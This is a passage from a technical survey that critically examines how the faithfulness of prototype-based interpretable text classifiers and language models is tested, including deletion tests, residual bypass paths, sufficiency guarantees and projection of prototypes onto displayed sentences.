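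The trends in the proto-lm experiment can also appear in a model whose ranking carries almost no information. For example, an invented two-class model has 100 prototypes per class. Prototypes of the predicted class all score 0.8, and the others all score 0.2. The class weights are proto-lm's initial values, 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for any other. The predicted class has a logit of 80 − 10 = 70, and the formulas give these values.

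| | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comp, most similar deleted | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| Suff, most similar kept | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.54 | −0.14 |
| Comp, least similar deleted | −0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Suff, least similar kept | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.14 |

Comprehensiveness rises along the first row and sufficiency falls along the second. Deleting the least similar prototypes changes little, and keeping only those destroys the prediction. The model reproduces all four published trends even though none of its prototypes matters more than any other of its class, and an explanation that picked five of the hundred at random would be as good as any. The trends show that similar prototypes tend to support the predicted class and dissimilar ones don't. That is worth confirming, but it doesn't show that the few prototypes in an explanation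 determined the prediction. A comparison with randomly chosen prototypes, one of the controls in a later section, would distinguish these two claims.

The arithmetic doesn't determine how concentrated the contributions are. If ten prototypes out of a thousand supply 90 per cent of the gap, a short explanation can be nearly complete, but not if they supply 5 per cent. Deleting sets of several sizes measures this concentration, though a tester could also calculate it from the stored contributions. Deletion can also expose a bad ranking. Xie and colleagues ranked prototypes by similarity, which ignores the class weights, so their ranking could have failed the test. A ranking by contribution can't fail it, because removing the prototypes with the largest contributions always produces the largest possible drop in the logit for a set of that size.

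Deleting a prototype is a real experiment when the sum over prototypes does not describe the whole path to the prediction. This happens when the tester deletes the prototype before normalisation, which changes the other scores, or when part of the prediction bypasses the prototypes, which the next section covers.

### The sentence missing from the test

Koulogeorge and colleagues criticise the proto-lm experiment on different grounds. The displayed sentences play no part in proto-lm's calculation, so the deletion experiment never tested the explanation that readers see. They write that it produced a "false sense of the model's faithfulness". The critique is largely a retraction, since its four writers include all three people who wrote the proto-lm paper.

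They think the two measures would become valid again if a designer first projected the prototypes onto their displayed sentences, because deleting a prototype would then be the same as deleting its sentence. But they didn't run the experiment before and after projection, because they thought the results before projection would be meaningless.

That reason applies to only half of the comparison. By their own account, the results after projection would have been meaningful, but they don't report those either. Elsewhere in the paper they write that no existing measure can quantify faithfulness at the level of examples, which is hard to reconcile with the view that projection makes two of those measures meaningful again. They base their argument instead on the projection principle of Chen and colleagues.

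Calling the results before projection "meaningless" is also too strong, because they are still evidence about whether certain vectors decided the case. Projection would not answer the arithmetic objection, since the logit would still be a sum and the two measures would still add up to 1. It would let a tester attach the numbers to sentences, but it would not make the test harder to pass.

The other half of the proposed repair, Faithful Retrieval, would improve the measures as a side effect. It leaves proto-lm with no negative contributions to the predicted class, so both measures stay between 0 and 1, and large positive and negative contributions can't cancel to give a logit near zero.

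Xie and colleagues used the displayed sentences in a different experiment. They showed crowd workers 50 examples each from SST2 and QNLI, along with the five most similar prototypes, and asked them to predict the model's decision. Workers predicted it correctly 90.0 per cent of the time on SST2 and 92.0 per cent on QNLI, compared with 42.3 and 48.7 per cent with randomly chosen prototypes. With LIME, they reached 87.3 and 90.3 per cent.

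These numbers can't fill the gap that Koulogeorge and colleagues identified. The best proto-lm models are 97.0 per cent accurate on SST2 and 94.6 per cent on QNLI, so a worker who ignored the prototypes and answered the question correctly would nearly always match the model. The random condition is also a doubtful baseline, because workers who saw random prototypes did worse than chance on both tasks, which suggests that the prototypes misled them.

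### Sufficiency as a guarantee

Sufficiency in DeYoung and colleagues' sense is a matter of degree and depends on one hypothetical case, in which every prototype outside the explanation scores zero. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for image classifiers of the kind Chen and colleagues built. They count an explanation as sufficient only if every input that fits it gets the same prediction, and they call such an explanation an Abductive Latent Explanation. "Abductive" is their field's term for an explanation that guarantees the prediction, and "latent" means that the explanation refers to vectors inside the network rather than to pixels.

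Their example is a classifier that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. For one photograph, the scores are 1 for an emperor's beak, 3 for an emperor's neck patch, 1 for a black back and white belly, 8 for a royal's beak and 2 for a royal's crest. The royal class wins with a logit of 115 to 47. An explanation that shows only the top prototype would be "this is a royal penguin because of its beak". The same explanation fits a second photograph with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, since the royal beak again scores highest at 8, but there the emperor class wins by 137 to 115.

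The keeping test wouldn't detect the problem. With only the royal beak in the model, the logits are 80 and 0, so the royal probability is practically 1 and sufficiency by probability is practically perfect. That result is correct for a photograph in which everything else scores zero, but the reader knows from the explanation only that the other scores are no higher than 8.

Soria and colleagues turn this into a procedure that starts by showing only the prototype with the highest score. Each hidden prototype could then have any score from zero up to the lowest score shown. For each rival class, the procedure assumes the worst case, in which hidden prototypes that favour the rival get the maximum score and those that favour the predicted class get zero. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation guarantees the prediction. Otherwise, the procedure adds the prototype with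 the next highest score and checks again.

For the first penguin, showing the royal beak alone fails because the emperor class is 96 ahead in the worst case. Adding the emperor's neck patch completes the explanation, since every hidden score is then at most 3 and the royal class stays at least 14 ahead. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but its low score limits what else could be in the picture. The running example is similar. A alone has a good sufficiency of 0.066 by probability, but C and D could score as high as 0.9 while B scores zero, which would put the negative class ahead by 2.25. Showing A and B together limits C and D to at most 0.6 and keeps the positive class at least 0.30 ahead.

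Trained image models need far longer explanations. The table gives the average number of prototypes that Soria and colleagues had to show for models that began training with ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start of training | Needed on average | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | no cases |
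| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Ten prototypes, a usual number to display, were enough on average to guarantee the prediction only on MNIST. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, a preliminary workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, had tested a less accurate bird classifier. For that model, ten prototypes were not enough for any image, and the average needed was 427 of 2,000. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations of such networks are misleading, since other inputs could fit the same explanation and get a different prediction. They concede that an explanation with hundreds of prototypes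 is not readable, which they treat as a finding about the networks.

How much this should worry designers of text classifiers depends on whether an explanation ought to guarantee anything. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by two symptoms doesn't claim that everyone with those symptoms has the disease. Average sufficiency is adequate for readers who only want to know which prototypes contributed most to the label. But a reader who sees three sentences and concludes that a similar review would get the same label is relying on strict sufficiency, and the keeping test provides no evidence for that.

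The worst case is also too pessimistic, because it treats the hidden scores as independent when the positions of the prototypes constrain them. If a text lies 0.2 from one prototype, and that prototype lies 1.5 from another, the text must lie between 1.3 and 1.7 from the second. Using this rule, Soria and colleagues cut the average on CIFAR-10 from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7, and on CIFAR-100 from 896.6 to 323.2, the latter on a sample of five images per class. The networks for these two datasets are the closest to text classifiers, because they compress each image into one vector, as ProtoTEx and proto-lm do with a text. The other networks keep a grid of vectors for different parts of the image, and the rule usually gave no such reduction for them.

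The number of prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction also depends on the design of the final layer. In the 2026 comparison, Soria and colleagues found that PIP-Net needed only 18 on average for the bird images, against 314 for the design of Chen and colleagues. PIP-Net's class weights are never negative and are mostly zero, so few hidden prototypes can help a rival class. Its softmax also limits the scores of hidden prototypes, because if the displayed prototypes already account for 0.9 of the match, the rest can share only 0.1. Cosine scores, by contrast, can be as low as −1, so a hidden prototype of the predicted class can count against that class.

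Even the strict guarantee covers only the steps after the encoder. The workshop paper acknowledges that each explanation assumes, without stating it, that the network has encoded the input properly. A guarantee that every text with these scores will be classified as positive does not specify which texts get these scores.

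## Deleting prototypes when part of the prediction bypasses them

The tests in the last section assume that all the evidence for a class passes through the prototypes. In some models, evidence can also reach the prediction by another route, which can make a deletion test misleading. The prediction may not change even when the tester deletes every prototype in the explanation, or the other route may restore exactly the evidence that the deletion removed.

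### A constant in the final layer

A bias is the simplest way for part of the prediction to bypass the prototypes. Suppose the running example has a bias of 0.75 for the positive class. The gap between the logits rises from 1.25 to 2.00, and the positive probability from 0.777 to 0.881. With all four prototypes deleted, the gap is still 0.75, so the classifier gives every text a positive probability of 0.679. The bias also distorts the keeping test. Keeping only prototype D gave a positive probability of 0.401 without the bias, but gives 0.587 with it. D alone would therefore appear to reproduce the positive prediction, even though it counts against the positive class.

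Das and colleagues left the bias out of ProtoTEx for this reason, and their early experiments with normalised distances showed no difference between models with and without one. But a model without a bias term can still add a constant to its logits. If a softmax makes the similarity scores add up to 1, adding 0.75 to every prototype's weight for the positive class adds exactly 0.75 to the positive logit of every text. The class weights then contain a bias, and a deletion test counts it as part of the prototypes' contribution. Distances normalised across the prototypes add up to 0, so the same change to ProtoTEx's weights would have no effect.

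### How PRISM forms a prediction

A residual path can contribute much more to the prediction than a bias can, because it carries information about the particular text, while a bias is the same for every text. PRISM, the language model by Ley and colleagues, has such a path. Its classes are the roughly 50,000 tokens of its vocabulary. The largest version has 16,384 prototypes, and a separate class weight for every prototype-token pair would add more than 800 million parameters to a model of 1.6 billion.

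PRISM avoids this by placing the prototypes in the same space as the network's hidden state *z*, the vector that summarises the text so far. An ordinary language model multiplies *z* by an output matrix *W*, which has one row per token, to get the logits. PRISM first computes the cosine similarity between *z* and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the highest few (32 in the largest version). These scores *a* weight the prototypes *p* in a sum that approximates *z*. Whatever the sum misses is the residual *r*:

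$$\hat{z} = \sum_i a_i\, p_i \qquad\qquad r = z - \hat{z}$$

Multiplying both parts by *W* splits the logits in the same way:

$$\text{logits} = Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

The entry of *Wp* for a given token acts as the class weight, so each product is a contribution in the usual sense. In one example, a small PRISM model is given the text "it can be fixed with a little" to continue. One active prototype supports "bit", as in "a little bit", and another supports "help", "work" and "fix".

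The equation holds exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder. It would hold even if the prototypes were random vectors, so its exactness is no evidence for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split between named concepts and a residual, which is also exact by algebra. In either design, a tester needs to know how much of the prediction ends up in the residual.

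### Why the residual has to stay fixed

Suppose a tester deletes prototype *j* and then lets the model compute the residual again. The approximation of *z* has lost *a*<sub>j</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>, so the remainder grows by the same amount:

$$r' = z - (\hat{z} - a_j p_j) = r + a_j p_j$$

The new logits are *Wr′* plus the contributions of the remaining prototypes, which again equals *Wz*. Suppose two prototypes contribute 2.0 and 1.0 to the logit for "help" and the residual contributes 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Deleting the larger prototype contribution should leave 1.5. If the tester recomputes the residual, it contributes 2.5 and the logit is still 3.5. The tester would conclude that no prototype matters, even after deleting all of them.

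Ley and colleagues therefore hold the residual constant when they delete or amplify a prototype, so deletion subtracts *a*<sub>j</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub> from the hidden state. The tester should also keep the set of active prototypes fixed, or the next most similar prototype will replace the deleted one.

Even a fixed residual can contain a second copy of the deleted evidence. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if *z* points in the same direction as a prototype but is twice as long, the score is 1 and the prototype accounts for only half of *z*. The residual is the other half and supports the same tokens. PRISM's training penalises large residuals, which limits this overlap but does not rule it out. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related problem in a model with an unlabelled layer beside its layer of named concepts. The paper adds a training step that removes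 information about the concepts from the unlabelled layer, which makes the model easier to steer through the concept layer.

### How much of PRISM's prediction the residual carries

Ley and colleagues measured this on 124-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They removed either the residual or all the prototypes and recorded the increase in loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token. Coverage is the average similarity between each prototype and the closest token encoding in held-out text.

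| Model | Loss with both parts | Increase without the residual | Increase without the prototypes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active prototypes | 1.253 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 0.989 |
| 16 active prototypes | 1.251 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 0.987 |
| 64 active prototypes | 1.246 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 0.987 |
| 16 active, no clustering terms in training | 1.244 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 0.179 |

With 16 active prototypes, the typical probability of the correct token is 0.29. It falls to 0.15 without the residual and below 0.0001 without the prototypes. Ley and colleagues conclude that the prototypes account for most of the predictive computation. The comparison supports this, but the loss exaggerates the difference. A small residual produces small logits, which spread the probability thinly over 50,000 classes. If the residual gave the correct token a logit 3 higher than those of 50,000 equal rivals, that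 token would still rank first, but with a probability of only 0.0004. Counting how often the top-ranked token stays the same would avoid this problem.

The table also shows that the residual matters most when the fewest prototypes are active, so a shorter explanation leaves out more of the prediction. Without the clustering terms (last row), the vectors are no longer close to real text, but deleting them does almost as much damage, so these deletions can't establish that the prototypes resemble real text.

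The residual's share also depends on how it is defined. For the model with 16 active prototypes, one table in the paper lists the residual's share as 0.147, while another lists the prototypes' share of the positive support for the correct token as 0.941. These sum to more than 1, so they must measure different things. By the second measure, prototypes added to an already trained language model provided only 0.60 to 0.72 of the support, which suggests that the bypass is a bigger concern in retrofitted models.

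### Suppressing sexual content in PRISM

The largest suppression experiment targeted sexual content in a 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model. Ley and colleagues compared the tokens each prototype favours with a list of keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, or 0.52 per cent. Some were false positives that concerned gender or demographics in general. They then generated 50,000 pairs of continuations from prompts designed to elicit explicit text, using suppression for one continuation in each pair. Another language model gave each continuation separate scores from 0 to 2 for sexual content and writing quality.

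Suppression lowered the average content score from 0.668 to 0.154, while writing quality hardly changed, from 1.010 to 1.003. Among the 555 pairs in which the unsuppressed text scored 2, the average content score fell to 0.144. This subset probably overstates the effect, because only 1.1 per cent of unsuppressed texts scored 2 and a second unsuppressed attempt at the same prompts would probably have scored lower too.

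The operation was also much stronger than deletion. Ley and colleagues added

$$\alpha \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

to the logits, where *S* is the set of flagged prototypes. Setting α to −1 would cancel an active prototype's contribution, but they used −5. A prototype that had added 1.0 to a word's logit now subtracted 4.0. Suppression also covered flagged prototypes that were similar to the hidden state but not among the active ones, and these had contributed nothing in the first place. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one pushes the model away from these 86 directions, which is a different question from how much the original text depended on them. In a sweep of strengths, the content score fell steadily as α went from 0 through −1, −2 and −5 to −20. Quality held up to −5 and dropped sharply at −20.

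The flagged prototypes favour sexual words, so by the arithmetic of the final layer, subtracting them must lower the logits of those words. The effect on the whole text doesn't follow from this arithmetic, because each generated token goes back into the network and changes the hidden states after it. Over 128 tokens the model could have returned to the subject in other words or lapsed into nonsense, but on average it did neither. This is good evidence that the prototypes can control the topic of a text. Suppressing 86 other prototypes equally hard would show how much the effect depends on which prototypes are suppressed.

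The quality result is weaker than it looks, since a score of 1 means understandable text with problems, and the model was already at that level before suppression. In one published pair, the suppressed model responds to a prompt about explicit content with a muddled passage on camera settings, and both versions score 1. For models of this size, Ley and colleagues report a reconstruction error of about 0.06, which measures how closely the prototypes approximate the hidden state and can't be converted into a share of the logits. The share from the story models may not apply here either, since Madsen and colleagues found that in larger models more of the prediction passes through concepts and less through the residual.

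In another experiment, Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and fitted a small linear correction to its active prototypes for each of four multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by 2.72 points on average, compared with 0.32 for the same procedure on features extracted from the hidden states after training. More than half of the total gain came from one task, and two-option tasks showed no consistent improvement. The prototypes evidently contain information that the model was not using well. This makes them useful for correcting answers, but doesn't show that they explain the model's original answers.

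### Deleting channels in the Prototype Transformer

In PRISM the prototypes act only at the last step. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts them inside every layer, where they replace self-attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier words. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel. A write gate sends earlier tokens into the channels according to how similar they are to the prototypes, each channel keeps a fading average of what it receives, and a read gate sets how much the current token takes from each channel. Skip connections carry the token's own vector around the channels. These prototypes have no displayed sentences, and Yordanov and colleagues interpret them from the texts that activate them most.

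When one of these prototypes is deleted, later layers process whatever remains, so there is no leftover term to hold fixed, and finding the effect requires running the model again. In a 12-layer model, Yordanov and colleagues found one prototype that responded to words such as "women" and "girls", another that responded to "man" and "boy", and a control with no clear gender preference. They deleted each by setting its write gate to zero and measured the relative change in the probability of "women" in five contexts.

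| Words before "women" | Probability before deletion | "Female" prototype deleted | "Male" prototype deleted | Control deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "inequalities of" | 3.21% | −16.6% | +17.0% | +2.3% |
| "empowering" | 4.24% | +1.4% | +7.1% | +0.4% |
| "protect the rights of" | 13.54% | −2.3% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| "equal opportunities for" | 10.14% | +3.5% | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| "disproportionately affects" | 11.87% | −1.7% | −2.6% | −0.3% |

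Yordanov and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the probability fell from 3.21 to about 2.7 per cent. The sentence in that row activated the female prototype more strongly than any other in the data. A language model wrote the other four when asked for similar sentences, and the deletions had small effects on them, in both directions. The deletions did little other damage, since perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the whole sentence, changed by less than 1 per cent.

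The results for other concepts are mixed. Deleting a "New Zealand" prototype lowered the probability of "Zealand" by 10 per cent on average over four sentences. For "COVID", Yordanov and colleagues trained three models from different random starting points and found a matching prototype in each. They report an average drop of 4.5 per cent, but that figure uses only the most negative of the three results for each sentence. The average of all 41 reported values is a drop of 0.2 per cent, and only 20 of them are drops, so deleting the prototype had no reliable effect on the word's probability.

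Yordanov and colleagues state that setting either gate to zero removes the whole channel, and in their formula both operations remove the same term. Yet in the "inequalities of" sentence, zeroing the write gate lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6 per cent, while zeroing the read gate raised it by 7.6 per cent. At least one of the operations must have done something besides deleting the channel.

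Another test suggests how much of the prediction bypasses the gates. Yordanov and colleagues changed 3,500 sentences without changing their meaning, for example by adding a typo, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. They then ran each changed sentence with the gate values from the original. If the gates had transmitted the disturbance, this should have undone most of it. The disturbance fell by a fifth for changes in punctuation and by a tenth for typos. Among the other five kinds of change, it rose slightly for two and fell by 4 per cent or less for the rest. Yordanov and colleagues conclude that the prototypes help to keep predictions stable, but for most kinds of change the figures suggest that stability depends on the content of the channels and the skip connections instead.

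### The check to run first

Before deleting individual prototypes, a tester should find out how much of the prediction passes through them at all. The share of the gap between the predicted class *c* and the runner-up *k* is

$$\text{prototype share} = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,(w_{cj} - w_{kj})}{\text{logit}_c - \text{logit}_k}$$

In the running example with a bias of 0.75, the prototypes supply 1.25 / 2.00, or 62.5 per cent, of the gap. The next step is to delete all the prototypes, holding the bypass fixed, and see which class wins. Here the positive class still does. Both steps are necessary because prototypes can supply most of the gap without being needed for the decision. With a bias of −0.75, the share would be 250 per cent and deleting the prototypes would reverse the prediction.

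The tester should then do the opposite and disable the bypass. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, built a measure on this for image classifiers that predict from named concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", plus an unlabelled side channel. They replace the side channel's values with values that do not depend on the input, for instance by averaging over the training data, and count how often the predicted class stays the same. With 1,000 test inputs, the count has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. (Debot and Marra give 2, but their formula yields 4.3.)

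Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the concepts contained all the information the task required. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without the side channel largely fixed this in models with a flexible final stage. On a task that a linear layer can't solve from the concepts alone, models with a linear final stage could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. Prototype classifiers may have the same problem, since they normally end in a linear layer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler remedy, switching the whole side channel off at random during training, but Debot and Marra found that it helped less than their penalty.

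Evaluations of a prototype classifier with a bypass should therefore report the percentage of predictions that stay the same without the prototypes and the percentage that stay the same without the bypass. If both are high, the two routes carry overlapping evidence, and a small drop after deleting one prototype doesn't mean that the model ignored it. If only the percentage without the prototypes is high, the bypass determines the predicted class, and ranking the prototypes does little to explain why the model chose it.

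## Replacing a prototype with the sentence shown for it

Proto-lm and ProtoTEx compute with learned prototype vectors but display nearby training sentences, which deletion tests do not cover. To check whether the difference between vector and sentence matters, a tester can replace the prototype with the sentence's encoding and recompute the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the sentence is a fair substitute for the vector.

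In the running example, suppose the review scores 0.6 on prototype B but only 0.3 on the encoding of B's sentence. Replacing B with that encoding reduces B's contribution to the positive logit from 1.20 to 0.60 and changes its contribution to the negative logit from −0.30 to −0.15. The gap between the logits shrinks from 1.25 to 0.50, and the positive probability falls from 0.777 to 0.622. Deleting B lowered it to 0.438. B's sentence therefore accounts for half of what B added to the gap (0.75 of 1.50), and a reader who takes the sentence as the reason for the prediction overestimates its effect.

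### The faithfulness gap

Koulogeorge and colleagues call the distance between a prototype and the encoding of its displayed sentence the faithfulness gap. They measured it as a Euclidean distance for each prototype in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, SST5 and HoC (the Hallmarks of Cancer corpus, which sorts biomedical texts into 11 classes). A perfectly faithful prototype would have a gap of zero, and every prototype in both models had a gap above zero. ProtoPatient had a smaller gap, which they attribute to starting each prototype as the average encoding of its class and to a training objective with no clustering terms.

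A gap above zero between a prototype and the sentence shown for it is weak evidence against the explanation, because unprojected prototypes almost never coincide with a training example. The gap's size matters only relative to the other distances in the model. A gap of 0.1 is trivial if texts usually lie 5 away from a prototype, but serious if the best matches lie 0.2 away. Koulogeorge and colleagues compare the gaps with zero, but not with the distances between prototypes and texts.

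Xie and colleagues had already measured a normalised version of the same distance in 2023, as a sign of good training. Proto-lm's prototypes were much closer to their sentences than prototypes trained with Chen and colleagues' objective, and about as close as ProtoTEx's. Neither paper reports how many predictions depend on the remaining distance.

### How far a gap can move a score

The triangle inequality limits the damage. Soria and colleagues use it to limit the scores of hidden prototypes, and it holds for any true distance, including the Euclidean one. Let *z* be the encoding of the text, *p* the prototype and *e* the encoding of the displayed sentence. Then

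$$|d(z, e) - d(z, p)| \le d(p, e)$$

Replacing a prototype with its sentence changes the distance from the text by at most the faithfulness gap, which is the distance between the prototype and the sentence. This follows from the triangle inequality.

The effect on the prediction depends on the score function. If the running example uses Ming and Qu's score, exp(−*d*²), B's score of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of 0.71. With a gap of 0.1, the sentence's distance from the review is between 0.61 and 0.81 and its score is between 0.51 and 0.69, so the positive probability can't fall below 0.738. A sentence must have a gap of at least 0.38 to score 0.3, and a gap of at least 0.80 to score below 0.1 and reverse the prediction.

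The bound is a worst case, because the effect of the replacement also depends on direction. A gap of 0.38 allows the sentence to score anything from 0.30 to 0.90. If the directions from the prototype to the sentence and to the review are at right angles, the sentence scores 0.52. The effect can therefore differ greatly between two prototypes with the same gap, or between two texts compared with the same prototype.

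Proto-lm instead uses the inverse of the distance. Suppose its score is 1/*d* and the gap between a prototype and the sentence shown for it is 0.1. If a text is 0.2 from the prototype, replacing the prototype with the sentence can change its score from 5 to anything between 3.3 and 10. If the text is 2.0 away, the score can only change from 0.50 to between 0.48 and 0.53. The same gap therefore affects the closest matches most, and those are the ones proto-lm displays.

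Das and colleagues use squared distances in ProtoTEx. These are not true distances, so replacing a prototype with its sentence can change them by more than the gap between the two. If a text is 3 away from the prototype and the gap is 0.5, the squared distance can rise from 9 to 12.25.

Cosine similarity needs a similar correction, since the inequality applies to the angle between two vectors and not to its cosine. This matters for PRISM, which deliberately leaves out projection. Ley and colleagues argue that a language model's state at one position represents a whole distribution of possible next words, while the training text shows only one, so they treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster. Instead of projecting, they report coverage, which ranged from about 0.94 to 1.00 in their larger models, and take this as a sign that prototypes stay near real text. But coverage is an average cosine,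 and a cosine of 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees. If a prototype has a similarity of 0.94 to its nearest real token, a hidden state with a similarity of 0.60 to the prototype could have a similarity of anything from 0.29 to 0.84 to that token. High average coverage makes large errors unlikely but doesn't rule them out. A replacement test would show whether they occur.

For all the prototypes together, let Δ be the largest change in each score that its gap allows. Replacing every prototype at once can't change the predicted class *c* if, for every rival class *k*,

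$$\sum_j |w_{cj} - w_{kj}|\,\Delta_j < \text{logit}_c - \text{logit}_k$$

A tester who has the model can skip the inequality and compute the new scores exactly. The inequality is more useful for judging published gaps, because it shows that a paper must also report the scores, the class weights and the margins between the logits for readers to tell whether the gaps matter.

### The condition in the original image work

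Chen and colleagues proved such a condition for their image classifier. Roughly, projection doesn't change a correct and confident prediction if it moves the prototypes only a little. The theorem assumes that every class has the same number of prototypes, *m′*, and that each prototype has a weight of 1 to its own class and 0 to all others. It also assumes that the image patch nearest to a prototype is still the nearest after projection. Text models with one vector per text meet this last assumption automatically.

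"A little" depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. For δ = 0.5, a prototype of a wrong class may move by at most 18 per cent of its distance from the image, and a prototype of the correct class by at most 22 per cent. Each prototype of the correct class must also start within 0.71 of the image. The logit of the correct class can then fall, and any other logit can rise, by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

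Projection does not change the prediction if the two highest logits are at least twice this amount apart. With ten prototypes per class, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the required margin is 16.2. It never drops below 13.9, even when δ is close to zero and the prototypes hardly move, so many predictions that fail the condition would also stay the same.

The theorem doesn't cover the text models. ProtoTEx learns its class weights freely and doesn't divide its prototypes among the classes, and proto-lm uses a different score. Even Chen and colleagues' own network meets the condition on weights only approximately, since the weights from each prototype to the other classes end up near zero. Koulogeorge and colleagues can therefore use Chen and colleagues' projection principle, but not the guarantee about predictions.

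### Projection during training is not a test

Several designers routinely project their prototypes. *ProtoryNet* (2020), a text classifier, moves each prototype to the closest training sentence every ten passes through the data. Friedrich and colleagues project once and then retrain the final layer to fit the new prototypes, and Chen and colleagues also refit their final layer. These steps produce a better classifier whose sentences match its prototypes, but they can't show whether the old sentences described the old prototypes, because the retrained parts compensate for the change. A replacement test therefore has to freeze everything except the prototypes.

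The loss of accuracy that projection can cause suggests that prototype vectors contain information their nearest examples lack. Friedrich and colleagues warn that projection may move a prototype to a worse position and lower accuracy. They found this especially with prototypes for groups of words, whose encodings depend heavily on context. For those prototypes they dropped projection and displayed the nearest neighbour, which only approximates the prototype. *ProtoSolo* (2025), on image classification, found higher accuracy when training without projection, both for its own network and for that of Chen and colleagues. It recommends omitting the step because the prototypes still match recognisable image features. Even if they do, the higher accuracy means that some predictions differ, so the training images are not exact substitutes for the vectors.

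### Accuracy after Faithful Projection

Koulogeorge and colleagues project only after training, which is closer to a test. Their Faithful Projection step sets each prototype equal to the nearest training encoding, which for proto-lm must come from the prototype's own class. They combine this step with Faithful Retrieval, the ranking method that also disallows negative class weights, and call the combination Faithful Alignment.

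They compared models with and without the full method on SST2, SST5, QNLI, HoC and RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one text follows from another. They made 59 comparisons, using up to five encoders, from BERT-base to Llama-2-7b. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The average changes are the ones stated in the paper, which differ slightly from the averages of its individual results (−3.1 for ProtoTEx and +0.74 for ProtoPatient).

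| Model | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring sign | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm | +0.72 | 1.7 | −5.5 (RoBERTa-large, SST5) | +9.7 (BERT-base, HoC) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | 1.4 | −4.1 (BART-large, SST5) | +4.3 (BART-large, RTE) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | 3.5 | −14.5 (BART-large, RTE) | +2.3 (RoBERTa-large, SST5) |

ProtoTEx did worst on RTE, where accuracy fell from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent with BERT-base and from 77.6 to 63.1 with BART-large. RTE has two classes, so 53.0 is hardly better than guessing. With ELECTRA and Llama-2-7b, ProtoTEx lost about 0.6 points on average. Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that their method reduces accuracy only slightly overall.

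They suggest that ProtoTEx suffers because it doesn't assign its prototypes to classes before training. The nearest training example may then belong to a different class from the one the prototype supports, and projecting the prototype onto that example would turn evidence for one class into evidence for another. This is plausible, and they could easily check it by comparing the label of each displayed sentence with the class its prototype favours, but they don't report doing so.

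The ban on negative weights is another possible cause of ProtoTEx's drop in performance. The earlier two-prototype classifier uses raw distances, as the paper's version of ProtoTEx does, and gives each prototype a weight of −1 to its own class and 0 to the other. Setting its negative weights to zero makes every weight zero, so the classifier gives every text a probability of 0.5, although no prototype has moved. A model trained under the ban can learn other weights, so its performance may not fall this far. The published figures don't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of replacing prototypes with sentences.

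ProtoPatient has no class weights to change, so it avoids this problem and its results come closest to a test of projection alone. Its average barely moved, which is the paper's best evidence that displayed sentences can stand in for prototypes. However, it also has the smallest gap and only one prototype per class, so the result may not carry over to models with hundreds of prototypes.

### What steady accuracy can hide

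Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a replacement preserved the predictions. A replacement that turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones changes 80 predictions but leaves accuracy the same. For proto-lm with BERT-base on SST2, accuracy went from 90.0 to 90.8 per cent. If both figures come from the same trained model, the share of changed predictions could be anywhere from 0.8 to 19.2 per cent.

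For the same reason, a gain in accuracy counts as much as a loss against the claim that the displayed sentences described the original model. Accuracy on a fixed test set can rise only if some predictions change, so the 9.7-point gain on HoC means that at least 9.7 per cent of predictions changed. The gain is still evidence that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. Without the HoC result, proto-lm's average gain would be 0.3 points instead of 0.72.

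Koulogeorge and colleagues also trained models on SST2 and tested them, without further training, on longer film reviews and on tweets. Models with the full method were more accurate than models without it, and the difference grew with the number of prototypes. They take this as evidence that the aligned prototypes generalise well, but it also means that models with and without the method often disagreed on unfamiliar texts, where a user may need the explanation most.

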